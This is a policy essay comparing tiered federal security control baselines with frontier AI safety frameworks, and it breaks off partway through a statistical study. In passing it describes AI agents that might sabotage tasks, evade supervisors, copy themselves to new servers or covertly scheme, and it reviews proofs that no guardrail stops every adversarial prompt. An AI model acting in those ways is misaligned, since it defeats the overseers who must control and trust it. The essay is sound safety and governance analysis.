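# Tiered Security Control Baselines as a Template for Frontier AI Safeguards

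## How security baselines and AI capability tiers work

A security baseline is a list of protective measures that every computer system of a given importance must start from. In a tiered baseline, the list is longer for a system whose failure could kill people than for one whose failure would be a nuisance. US federal agencies have protected their unclassified systems this way since the mid-2000s, and private firms meet comparable lists when they take card payments or work for the Defense Department. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published promises with a similar structure, in which models with more dangerous abilities get stronger protection. Should the companies build those promises like security baselines, with numbered requirements for each tier, written reasons for every exception and someone whose job is to check compliance? The answer depends partly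 on design, and partly on whether such lists have reduced break-ins where governments and industries have relied on them and what AI companies have done with their promises so far.

### What a control is

Security specialists call each protective measure a control. The best-known collection of controls is Special Publication 800-53, a catalog from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards but cannot enforce them. A 2002 statute, the Federal Information Security Management Act, and White House budget office policy together make a minimum set of these controls mandatory for federal systems. Ren (2025), in *Comparing and Contrasting Security Standards Using Large Language Models*, counted 163 controls in the original 2005 edition and 298 in Revision 5, from 2020. Ren also found that over those years NIST moved away from prescribing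 particular tools. It now tends to describe the result a control should achieve and to leave blanks for organisations to fill in.

AC-2, "Account Management", is a typical entry. An organisation that adopts it must decide which kinds of user account to allow, name the people who manage them, require approval before anyone opens a new one, and review existing accounts at regular intervals. NIST leaves the length of the interval blank, and the number the organisation fills in becomes part of the requirement.

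The base control has numbered enhancements, which are optional unless a baseline requires them. AC-2(3), for example, requires the organisation to disable accounts that have expired or been inactive too long. A low-tier system needs only the base control. A moderate-tier system also needs six enhancements, including AC-2(3), and a high-tier system needs two more, one of which is monitoring accounts for atypical use. Another four enhancements are in the catalog but not assigned to any tier, so organisations can choose whether to add them.

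### The federal procedure

Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, an agency begins by listing the types of information a system holds. For each type, it rates the potential impact of three kinds of loss as low, moderate or high. Somebody might read the information without permission (a loss of confidentiality), alter or destroy it (integrity), or stop legitimate users from reaching it (availability).

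NIST defines the levels in words, without dollar figures or casualty counts, so two careful officials could rate the same system differently. Low means a "limited" adverse effect, where the agency still performs its primary functions but noticeably less well. Moderate means a "serious" effect, such as significant financial loss, or significant harm to people that stops short of death or life-threatening injury. High means a "severe or catastrophic" effect, such as loss of life or an agency becoming unable to perform one of its primary functions. The ratings also leave out the likelihood of an attack, so an obscure system and a frequent target of foreign spies get the same rating if a breach of either would do the same damage.

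Two maximums turn the ratings into a tier. Most systems hold several types of information, so for each kind of loss the system takes the highest rating that any of its information types received. Then, under a companion standard called FIPS 200, the system as a whole takes the highest of its three ratings. If low < moderate < high, then

tier = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability).

This is the high-water mark. A system is high-impact if any of the three objectives is rated high, and low-impact only if all three are rated low. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) explains that the rule is needed because the objectives depend heavily on one another. An intruder who steals an administrator's password has breached confidentiality, and can then use the password to falsify records or shut the system down. The rule is cautious and easy to apply, but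 it is also blunt, as the payroll example below shows.

The tier determines which security controls apply. SP 800-53B, published in 2020, contains the three security baselines and a privacy baseline that applies at every tier. The usual totals come from third parties who have added up the tables. Counting controls and enhancements together, cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map* lists 149 entries for low, 287 for moderate and 370 for high, and heuristiqs' *NIST Risk Management Framework SP 800-53 Security Controls* (2022) gives the same totals. Moderate therefore has 138 more entries than low, and high has 83 more than moderate. NIST (2025) updated the catalog in August 2025 but did not change the baselines.

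An agency tailors the baseline to its system before implementing it. For example, a system with no wireless network does not need the wireless controls, and a system in a shared data centre can inherit the centre's physical security. The agency may also consider cost. But it must account for every control in the baseline, and if it removes one, it must record the reason in a plan that the responsible officials approve. It may not remove controls that a law or policy requires. NIST's bulletin *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans* describes the newly revised guidance for writing these plans, under which each system has linked plans for security, privacy and supply-chain risk.

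When an agency cannot use a control but still needs the protection, it chooses a compensating control, a substitute that should protect the system about as well. NIST gives the example of a small organisation with too few staff to divide sensitive duties among them. It might instead audit more often or screen employees more strictly. Any organisation that uses a compensating control must explain why it could not use the original and accept any remaining risk.

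Tailoring can also mean adding controls. NIST states that the baselines rest on assumptions and do not address two threats that many organisations face: insiders and "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who work their way into a network and stay there. (Even the low baseline does include staff training on insider threats.) An organisation that expects either threat should add controls from the rest of the catalog. Both threats are central worries for a company guarding a valuable AI model, and copying the high baseline unchanged would not address them.

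An overlay is a published set of changes to a baseline for one kind of system, technology or threat, such as the industrial equipment that runs a factory. It saves the many organisations that would make the same changes from each working them out alone.

Next, an assessor checks whether the controls are in place and working, and these requirements also rise with the tier. Every federal system needs an assessment, but assessors must be independent only at moderate and high, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, is required only at high. Assessors have traditionally marked each control pass or fail on its own, but NIST now points out that one failed control may make no difference to the protection that a group of controls provides. It suggests that assessors also look at controls in groups that serve a common purpose.

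The authorising official, not the assessor, decides whether the system may run. This is a senior person in the agency who reads the results and either accepts the remaining risk or refuses it. Known weaknesses go into a plan of action with dates for fixing them. A system can therefore operate within the rules despite failed controls, provided that an identifiable person has agreed to it. The agency then keeps monitoring the system because staff, software and attackers change, and at the moderate and high baselines part of this monitoring must again be independent.

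### A payroll system, worked through

Agencies do not have to invent their ratings from nothing. NIST publishes a long guide, SP 800-60 volume 2, with provisional ratings for common types of government information. (Takamura (2026), in *NIST Updates*, still listed a new revision as upcoming in April.) Salaries fall under "payments", and the recommended ratings are:

- confidentiality: low, because disclosure would in most cases do limited harm;
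- integrity: moderate, because many small alterations can add up to large overpayments, and the publicity and clean-up that follow can be serious;
- availability: low, because payment processes generally tolerate delay.

The tier is the highest of the three ratings (low, moderate, low), so it is moderate. That single moderate rating increases the list from 149 controls to 287. Payroll files contain bank account numbers, which NIST flags as a source of significant financial loss, so an official might reasonably raise confidentiality to moderate too. The tier would still be moderate, because no rating would be higher than that.

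Tailoring can undo some of the high-water mark's excess. NIST lists the controls and enhancements that support only one objective: 39 for availability, 10 for confidentiality and 7 for integrity. If a system's rating for that objective is lower than its tier, the agency may drop those controls to the lower baseline, as long as a risk assessment supports the change and it doesn't weaken the security of the information the system uses to protect itself. The payroll system is rated low for availability and can wait a day, so the agency might save considerably by doing without an alternate processing site, a second location ready to take over if the first one fails.

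Suppose the agency then starts sending welfare benefits through the same system. A late salary is an annoyance to most people, but NIST warns that missing benefits can have consequences ranging from minor to life-threatening, and that the availability rating can rise to moderate or high. The agency chooses high and, to keep the example simple, the other two ratings stay the same. The tier becomes max(low, moderate, high), which is high, and the baseline gains 83 entries. The numbers below count controls and enhancements in four of the catalog's twenty families.

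| Family | Low | Moderate | High | Examples of what high adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency planning | 6 | 23 | 35 | Training with simulated emergencies; testing the recovery plan at the alternate site; separate storage for critical backups |
| Access control | 11 | 39 | 46 | Monitoring accounts for atypical use; limits on simultaneous sessions |
| Audit and accountability | 10 | 16 | 25 | Real-time alerts when logging fails; cryptographic protection of logs |
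| Assessment, authorization and monitoring | 8 | 10 | 14 | Penetration testing by an independent team |
| All families | 149 | 287 | 370 | |

The twelve additions in contingency planning all serve availability, as one would hope, and the alternate processing site that payroll could do without is required again. Few of the other 71 additions serve availability alone, so an agency that wanted only stronger availability protection gets more of nearly every kind of control. An agency worried about late benefits also has to hire penetration testers and monitor accounts for unusual behaviour. There is a case for this, since an intruder can stop payments just as a flood can.

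### Four other schemes

Much of the evidence on whether control lists work comes from several compliance schemes that are separate from this procedure or built on top of it. The schemes differ in who must comply and in what their tiers grade.

FedRAMP sets security requirements for cloud services that hold US federal agencies' data, using SP 800-53 controls in low, moderate and high tiers. A cloud company that wants this business has traditionally hired an accredited independent assessor.

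PCI DSS is the payment card industry's data security standard, which card companies impose by contract on any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. The requirements are much the same for everyone, but how a business demonstrates compliance depends on its transaction volume. Small merchants mostly complete a self-assessment questionnaire, while the largest undergo a yearly on-site assessment.

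CMMC applies to US defence contractors and has three levels. The middle level uses SP 800-171, NIST's list of requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' own systems. Contractors assess themselves at the bottom level. At the middle level, the contract determines whether an outside firm must assess them, and at the top level government assessors do so.

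Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed scheme with five basic technical controls, including firewalls and prompt software updates. It is voluntary, except for suppliers seeking certain public contracts. A firm applies for the ordinary certificate by answering a questionnaire, which a certification body reviews. The "Plus" certificate requires an assessor to test the same five controls directly.

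In PCI DSS and Cyber Essentials, higher tiers mostly mean stricter checks of the same controls. In FedRAMP and CMMC, higher tiers also require more controls. Anyone designing tiers for AI can use either approach, but the two are easy to confuse.

### Commitments keyed to what a model can do

An AI company's published policy of this kind is called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to write them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

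The company's basic commitment is to put stronger safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability, and to hold back until they are ready. The description of that ability is called a capability threshold. A common threshold is the ability to help a person with only basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The company tests its models against the threshold during training and before release, and the result determines which safeguards apply.

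The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two thresholds applied in sequence. Crossing the capability threshold shows only that the model could enable extreme harm if the company released it without further protection. The company then has to decide whether, with safeguards in place, the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. The Forum favors this conditional approach because nobody knows when a given ability will appear. A trigger commits a company to act before the danger arrives without requiring heavy protection years too early.

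Not every framework has all of these parts. Of the twelve in METR's survey, nine set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Seven said the company would try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it. A payroll office can look up its information type in a guide, but an AI company has to test its model to find out what it can do, and a half-hearted test can put the model in too low a tier.

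The second decision resembles the authorising official's, since in both cases somebody decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The Forum describes two ways to judge whether that risk is low enough. A company can hold to a fixed standard set at some past date, which is clear but may put it at a disadvantage if competitors are less careful. Or it can assess how much risk its model adds to a world that already contains other companies' models. This second approach adapts to circumstances but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each release seems to add only a little risk to the one before while the total keeps rising. A company may set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use.

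AI frameworks usually have no counterpart to the middle step of the federal procedure, which goes from a tier to a list of controls. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, which describes a result and leaves the means open. As an alternative to baselines, NIST allows an "organization-generated" approach, in which an organisation works out its own requirements and selects controls to meet them without a predefined list. Most AI frameworks look closer to this approach, though how much each company specifies varies and has changed over time.

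The safeguards themselves do three different jobs.

The most familiar safeguard is protecting the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers without the restrictions the developer built around it. The defences are largely ordinary information security, such as access limits, encryption and staff vetting. RAND, an American research institute, has graded them from SL1 to SL5 according to the attacker they should stop. In federal terms, theft of the weights is a loss of confidentiality. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's survey covered weight security.

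Preventing misuse is a different problem, because the person asking for help with a weapon may be a paying customer with a valid account. The system can help that person do serious harm with no break-in and no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Companies train models to refuse such requests, run filters on prompts and answers, restrict access to the most dangerous functions, and close accounts. All twelve policies included measures at this stage.

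The remaining job is to guard against harmful action by the model itself. A model working as an agent, with access to files, tools and other computers, might sabotage a task or evade its supervisors without any human asking it to. Safeguards include narrow permissions, monitoring of the model's actions, and a reliable way to stop it. Traditional control lists can help, since they already deal with employees who abuse their access, but the policies covered this job less thoroughly than the other two. In the same survey, only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI named "misalignment" or "loss of control" among the threats they covered, although some others addressed related dangers, such as a model that copies itself to new servers.

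## Whether the structure fits frontier AI

The idea of copying the federal structure is about as old as the frameworks. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023), Ee, O'Brien and colleagues asked NIST or an industry body to write a control catalog for frontier AI, modeled on SP 800-53, because none existed. They also warned that organisations working from such a catalog can find it hard to tell which activities matter most and whether the list covers the threats they face. Security officials can tolerate this drawback because they know a lot about the systems they protect. How well a catalog would work for frontier AI therefore depends partly on how much of that knowledge carries over to AI models.

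### Five points of comparison

Federal tiers rate a system by the harm that would follow if someone compromised it, while AI tiers rate a model by what it can do, which can hurt people without any compromise. This makes AI ratings harder to compare across risk areas. FIPS 199 rates losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability by the harm they would cause, so "high" means roughly the same for each and it makes sense to take the highest of the three. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk-management standards and found that the companies often left out how a test result translates into severity and likelihood. Until they supply that link, nobody can say whether "high" in biology is worse than "high" in cyberattack, so a rule that picks the highest rating would not reliably pick the greatest harm.

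The high-water mark also assumes that the things it combines depend on one another, as the three kinds of loss do. For AI, this is true of theft, because anyone who copies the weights gets every ability the model has, so the most dangerous ability should determine how well the company guards the weights. It is much less true of misuse, because a filter that catches questions about pathogens does nothing about malware. The maximum can also be too low, since two moderate hazards are rated moderate together even if the combination is far worse. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a gap of this kind in Google DeepMind's framework, which evaluates misuse, automated AI research and misalignment separately and so leaves out a malicious user working with a misaligned model.

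The pace of AI development makes some lists of controls obsolete faster than others. ISO reviews its standards every five years and its sister body IEC every three to twelve, as Ziosi and colleagues note, while AI companies release new models every few months. A list of phrases to block would be out of date within weeks. But the account-management control AC-2 has lasted since 2005 because it describes a duty and leaves the details blank, so the duty still applies even if attackers change their methods completely.

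A bigger difficulty is that nobody may know which controls to list. Administrators have decades of experience with backups and login rules. AI companies can borrow most of what they need to protect weights, but their filters and refusal training are newer, and users keep finding ways around them. Companies have even less to draw on for preventing harmful actions by the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that there are no established methods even for assessing the risk of dangerous autonomous behaviour, which includes fully automating AI research. It also contrasts AI companies, which mostly rely on qualitative judgment, with nuclear engineering, where analysts can often estimate risk from component failure rates.

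Last, an assessor needs to know what to assess. A federal system has a boundary, and the authorising official takes responsibility for what is inside it. But the same AI model may answer questions in a chat window, write code on a company's servers and carry out tasks in a customer's software, with different tools and supervision each time. DeepMind's reviewers immediately had trouble telling whether the company's safety claim covered only the bare model or also the memory, tools and filters around it. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. An assessor with a checklist would have had the same problem, because no one can verify that "monitoring is in place" until someone specifies where.

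### The high-water mark applied to an imagined model

Suppose a company rates a model separately for biology, cyberattack and automated AI research. It finds that the model could help a novice make a known pathogen (high), that it helps competent hackers work somewhat faster (moderate), and that it is a mediocre AI researcher (low). The high-water mark gives

tier = max(high, moderate, low) = high,

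and every high-tier safeguard applies. The ratings and safeguards in the table are invented.

| Hazard | Own rating | Safeguards that rating calls for | What the high-water mark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | High | Strict filters; identity checks for scientists who need hazardous detail | Nothing |
| Cyberattack | Moderate | Filters on requests for attack code; closing abusive accounts | Identity checks for anyone doing security testing |
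| Automated AI research | Low | Ordinary logs of what the model does | Safeguards that reliably stop a skilled, unsupervised AI researcher from sabotaging its work |
| Theft of the weights | High, because a thief gets the biology too | Protection against well-funded attackers | Nothing |

The cyberattack row shows the over-protection. A small firm that wants to test its own website must prove its identity because the model can provide detailed information about biological viruses. NIST handles such excess through tailoring, which works for federal systems because few of their controls serve only one objective. Nearly all misuse safeguards are specific to one hazard, so tailoring would remove most of what the rule added. It would be simpler to keep the three ratings separate and take the maximum only for safeguards that all the hazards share, such as weight security.

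The automated research row is worse, because there may be no known set of safeguards good enough for its last cell. The company could then leave the cell blank, in which case any model complies, or list the best measures available, in which case an assessor will check that they are in place without anyone knowing whether they are enough. The only safe entry is "do not proceed", which is a prohibition rather than a safeguard. But the high-water mark would then apply that prohibition to this model because of its biology rating, even though the model is bad at AI research. One unsolved problem would stop every high-tier model, whichever risk had put it in that tier, and the company would be under great pressure to weaken the entry.

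Under federal practice, an authorising official may accept a missing control if there is a plan with dates for fixing it, but nobody can give an honest date for a fix that depends on solving an open research problem.

### What NIST's proof shows

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that, by its account, shows no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. It concluded that developers should stop treating security as a job they can finish. NIST also publishes the control catalog, so this looks like an argument against lists of controls. A NIST scientist, Vassilev (2025), gave the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026.

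Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. He begins with an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A prompt is forbidden if the company's policy is to block it. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless sentence in front.

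1. Pick a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs are of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose that some checker, meaning a program that verifies proofs, could confirm the statement for one of them. Write a new program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof, shortest first, until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that prompt.
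3. The new program is short. Only the number n changes from case to case, and writing it down takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, then, the program is shorter than n.
4. But it has just output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm the statement, although the statement is often true.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the four steps establish a much narrower claim. The truth that the checker misses is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is dangerous. A filter can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that outputs it. A filter that blocks every prompt lets no attack through, though it also makes the model useless.

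A second theorem extends the argument to real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) provides a useful check, because although it studies outputs rather than prompts, one of its observations applies to both. If there is a maximum length, there are finitely many strings, so a perfect guard exists in principle, because someone could write out the right verdict for each. In practice, the obstacle is the number of prompts. Vassilev himself points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits in a modern model.

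Amer and colleagues state that if a model can produce any string, a guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies people care about, such as "no programs that do harm when run", no algorithm can decide this. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) distinguishes this general limit from a narrower one, which is that no finite blocklist can catch every dangerous program because there are infinitely many of them. A more general guardrail might catch them all, but only by also blocking some harmless programs.

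These results don't establish how often a guardrail fails, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error. The results also don't prove that updating a guardrail's rules works. Vassilev's theorem applies to the updated rules just as it did to the old ones, and he writes only that adding newly discovered attacks "may be effective". The case for updating is economic. NIST recommends red teams (specialists who look for attacks before real attackers find them), constant repairs, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that finding the next weakness costs more than attackers can afford. This is sensible advice that doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

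The proof is also compatible with a baseline. Its "fixed list" is a set of rules for judging prompts, whereas a security baseline is a list of duties, which can include continually updating those rules. An entry might require a company to attack its own filters every so many weeks and repair what it finds within so many days, with the numbers left blank as in AC-2. The proof does give a company good reason not to write particular filters into a baseline.

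Amer and colleagues suggest wording such entries as tolerated error rates, for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, rather than as rules that a system must never produce some kind of harmful content. The adversary matters because the expected loss can be large even when the average error rate is low. If attackers make a share α of all requests, succeed with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per request is at least α × σ × λ, however well the filter handles everyone else. As a hypothetical example, if one request in a million is an attack, one attack in a hundred succeeds, and each success causes a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $10 per request.

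They also suggest governing actions where possible. A monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, such as deleting backups, as long as it sees every action and can stop each one in time. Such a ban fits a control list very well, whereas judging whether text would lead somebody to do harm does not.

### Tiers for pathogens and plutonium

If a model is dangerous because of what it is, the better precedent may be a scheme that grades dangerous material, such as laboratory biosafety levels. These run from 1 to 4, and each level adds working practices, equipment and building features to the one below. The American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. St. Norbert College's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* lists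 the main criteria as how infectious an agent is, how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads, and the nature of the work.

Biologists also sort organisms into risk groups, which correlate with biosafety levels but do not equate to them, according to St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*. A risk assessment determines the level. The same organism can require different levels depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration, according to Lab Manager, a trade magazine. The scheme therefore grades a material in a particular use, which suits AI better than grading the model alone. The same model could belong in different tiers when it answers questions in a chat window and when it runs unsupervised on a company's servers.

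The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into Hazard Categories 1, 2 and 3, with a group below 3 for the least dangerous. Roughly, an uncontrolled release could have serious consequences beyond the site in Category 1, within the site in Category 2, and only close to the source in Category 3. The department's *DOE-STD-1027-2018* (2018) sets out the method, which starts from the inventory of radioactive material. Under the federal regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a contractor running a facility in any of the three categories must establish and maintain a "safety basis", which rests on a thorough understanding of the facility, the work, the hazards and the controls they need. The category does not come with a complete list of controls.

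Both schemes assign tiers on a basis closer to AI's than the federal computer baselines do. They fit best where the job is containment, as with protecting weights or testing a model inside the company. They fit less well when the company sells access to a model, because laboratories do not let millions of outsiders work with dangerous pathogens. A model can also suddenly become more hazardous when a customer connects it to new software, which does not happen with a pathogen. Measuring what a model can do if someone tries hard enough is much harder than weighing plutonium.

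Even categories based on the weight of plutonium leave room for argument. In 2021 the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, reviewed a rival method of categorizing facilities used by the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency. In the review, which the board sent to the department, the staff concluded that the method lacked technical justification and could put a facility in too low a category. Category 3 requires less analysis than Category 2, so analysts might then never identify controls that workers and the public needed. At the time, the department allowed contractors to use three approved methods. An AI company that designs its own capability tests has much more latitude than those contractors had, and it has a commercial reason to use that latitude.

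### What a list does well, and what an argument does well

The main advantage of a baseline is that it settles some questions in advance. A company racing a competitor cannot decide to skip a second login factor if the baseline requires one at every company. A baseline also lets outsiders compare companies, which Ziosi and colleagues found difficult with frameworks that use different terms, different procedures and thresholds with little stated justification. Compliance is also easy to check, since an assessor can find out whether accounts need a second factor without understanding neural networks.

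Checking that a control exists is easier than checking that it protects anything, so organisations can end up with control theater, meaning controls that satisfy an assessor and do little else. A list of controls is also only as good as its writers' understanding of the threat. An assessor who found every control in a NIST baseline in place would have no reason to raise the threat from insiders or advanced attackers.

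Unlike a control baseline, a safety case starts with a claim about one system that the developer has to defend. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulators in that tradition set goals and leave companies to show how they will meet them, which suits unusual systems for which nobody has written a good list of controls. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks.

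The benefit is that other people can challenge the reasoning. DeepMind's case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that this model lacked at least one of the two. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* disputes the premise that severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. In both cases, ordinary checks let through a single harmful change that nobody had tried to hide.

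The reviewers' own threshold for severe harm was $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths. Knight Capital falls short of it, but CrowdStrike is well above it, and one counterexample is enough to weaken DeepMind's claim that humans under normal oversight cannot do severe harm. Readers could test that claim because DeepMind had put it in writing, which would not have been possible if DeepMind had only ticked a box.

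Review on this scale is slow, however. Six people spent about a day a week for three months, roughly four months of one person's full-time work, examining one kind of risk from one model. They had to define "severe harm" themselves because the safety case did not. Meanwhile, the company was improving some of the abilities that the case relied on the model lacking, since customers want a model that understands its situation.

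### The Nimrod inquiry

Safety cases can also fail much more completely. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The plane's safety case had been completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a competently prepared safety case would have prevented the accident.

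The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These included the fire hazard that destroyed the plane. At the handover, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the analysis. The Ministry of Defence team later rated the fire risk "Tolerable", and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. Nearly everyone involved assumed that a plane with thirty years of service must be "safe anyway", so the safety case became a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

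The Nimrod safety case should worry anyone who sees safety cases as the cure for box-ticking. It had all the formal parts: hazards, classifications, an independent adviser and a signature. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, added that the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base had taken no part in writing the case, and that few knew it existed. He complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance. An earlier inquiry, into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had heard similar criticism of the railways.

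Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted to keep them. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety, and he wanted them short, easy to understand and written in-house with the people who operate the equipment. Feakins and colleagues see a danger of the same "paper safety" in AI. They argue that too much work on AI safety cases focuses on justifying the release of a finished model. They think the argument should begin with the design and continue for as long as anyone uses the system.

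### A fixed floor with a safety case on top

Lists and arguments are worth combining because they fail in different cases. In the combined design, each tier has a minimum set of safeguards that cannot be waived by argument, and the company must also write a safety case for whatever those safeguards leave unsettled. The nuclear rules already work somewhat like this, since a facility's category determines whether it needs a safety basis and how much analysis that basis requires.

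For the imagined model, the floor would cover weight security at the high level, because the defences are mostly familiar and an assessor can check them. It would also include the bans on specified actions and a requirement to test the biology filters against a stated adversary and an agreed error rate. The cyberattack safeguards would stay at moderate. If a later version became an excellent AI researcher, the floor would provide little protection, and the company would have to rely almost entirely on the safety case. It would then be crucial that the company does not proceed by default unless reviewers find the case persuasive, so that the empty cell in the table no longer counts as a pass.

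Because the minimum baseline covers routine matters, the safety case can be short. It should specify which model, tools and users it covers, what could go wrong when hazards combine, and what future finding would invalidate it. DeepMind's reviewers had trouble with all three.

One version of this design would turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to do this, because the method depends on developers being free to fit the argument to the system. But they do want industry standards for particular hazards, and point to the safety integrity levels that engineers use in cars and factories, where a risk assessment sets a target level and the designers must show how they reach it. A minimum set of separate, checkable safeguards is compatible with their view, provided that developers remain free to adapt the overall safety argument.

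The combination has weaknesses of its own. A company could argue that its model is safe merely because every safeguard required by the floor is in place, which would repeat the Nimrod team's mistake. Assigning a model to too low a tier would also do more damage than it does in a plain baseline. It would shorten the list of required safeguards and reduce the analysis that might have exposed the error, as the nuclear board's staff feared for facilities in too low a category. The capability tests therefore need outside scrutiny at least as much as the safety case does.

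Views also differ on who should write the case. Haddon-Cave wanted insiders who know the equipment to write it, while DeepMind's reviewers warn that developers who assess their own products are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. Both concerns can be met if insiders write the case and outsiders look for flaws in it. But the outsiders need access to the system and the authority to send the case back, since formal independence alone did not stop QinetiQ from signing.

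## Statistical studies of compliance and security incidents

A fixed baseline of required controls is worth its cost only if organisations that meet it have fewer incidents than they would have had without it. Researchers cannot observe the same firm in the same year both with and without the controls, so they compare different firms, or one firm at different times. But firms that adopt controls also differ from the rest in other ways that affect how often attackers get in.

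### Why simple comparisons mislead

Firms often buy security after a break-in. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) helps to establish the order of events by interviewing the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities in different years. Organisations that had reported no incident at the first interview gained all five Cyber Essentials controls between two interviews at 1.1 times the rate they lost them. The ratio was 1.8 among those that had reported a harmless incident and 2.5 among those whose incident had some impact. These categories exclude phishing because about three-quarters of organisations report it. A single round of interviews at the end would show good controls alongside a history of break-ins, which could be mistaken for evidence that the controls did nothing.

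Some organisations are also more attractive or more exposed targets than others. Of those that reported a harmful incident at the first interview, 57% reported another at the second, compared with 16% of those that had first reported no incident. The group adding controls fastest was therefore also the group that kept reporting harmful incidents. Size partly explains this, since big businesses can afford more security and are also more likely to report incidents. Excluding phishing, 74% of businesses with 500 or more employees reported an incident in the latest survey, against 62% of medium-sized ones.

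Firms with better security also detect more incidents. A firm that keeps no logs may have had intruders for months and will truthfully report that it knows of none. The UK analysts mention better detection as one possible reason large businesses report more damage than medium-sized ones.

All three problems make controls look less effective than they are. Self-selection makes them look more effective, because a firm that volunteers for a security scheme probably has careful managers who would have kept it safer than average anyway. Because these biases have opposite effects, even the sign of a raw correlation is poor evidence of whether controls work.

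### An Israeli directive as an instrument

Economists usually address this problem with an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes some firms to adopt more controls and has no other connection with how many incidents those firms suffer. A lottery for free security software would be ideal. The winners would have more controls by luck, so if they later had fewer incidents than the losers, the software would be the only plausible cause.

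*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, is an observational study of firms' use of government security guidance. In June 2017 the Israeli National Cyber Directorate issued more than 140 pages of guidance on how an organisation should defend itself. Three years later Israel's statistics bureau sent a compulsory survey to 2,500 private firms with more than ten employees, excluding agriculture, finance, education and health, and 81% replied. The study used the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, of which 384 said they had implemented it fully and 609 partly or not at all.

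Each firm marked which of 20 controls it used, and the average was 15. It also stated whether it had needed to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months, and 46% had. The method uses two equations, one for each of these answers:

S = γX + δI + u

Y = αX + βS + ε

S is the number of controls a firm has, and I is 1 if the firm fully implemented the guidance and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 if the firm had an incident and 0 otherwise. X represents characteristics that make a firm an attractive target, such as its size, revenue, industry and use of cloud services. The last term in each equation covers everything the researchers could not measure. They want to estimate β, the change in the probability of an incident caused by one more control.

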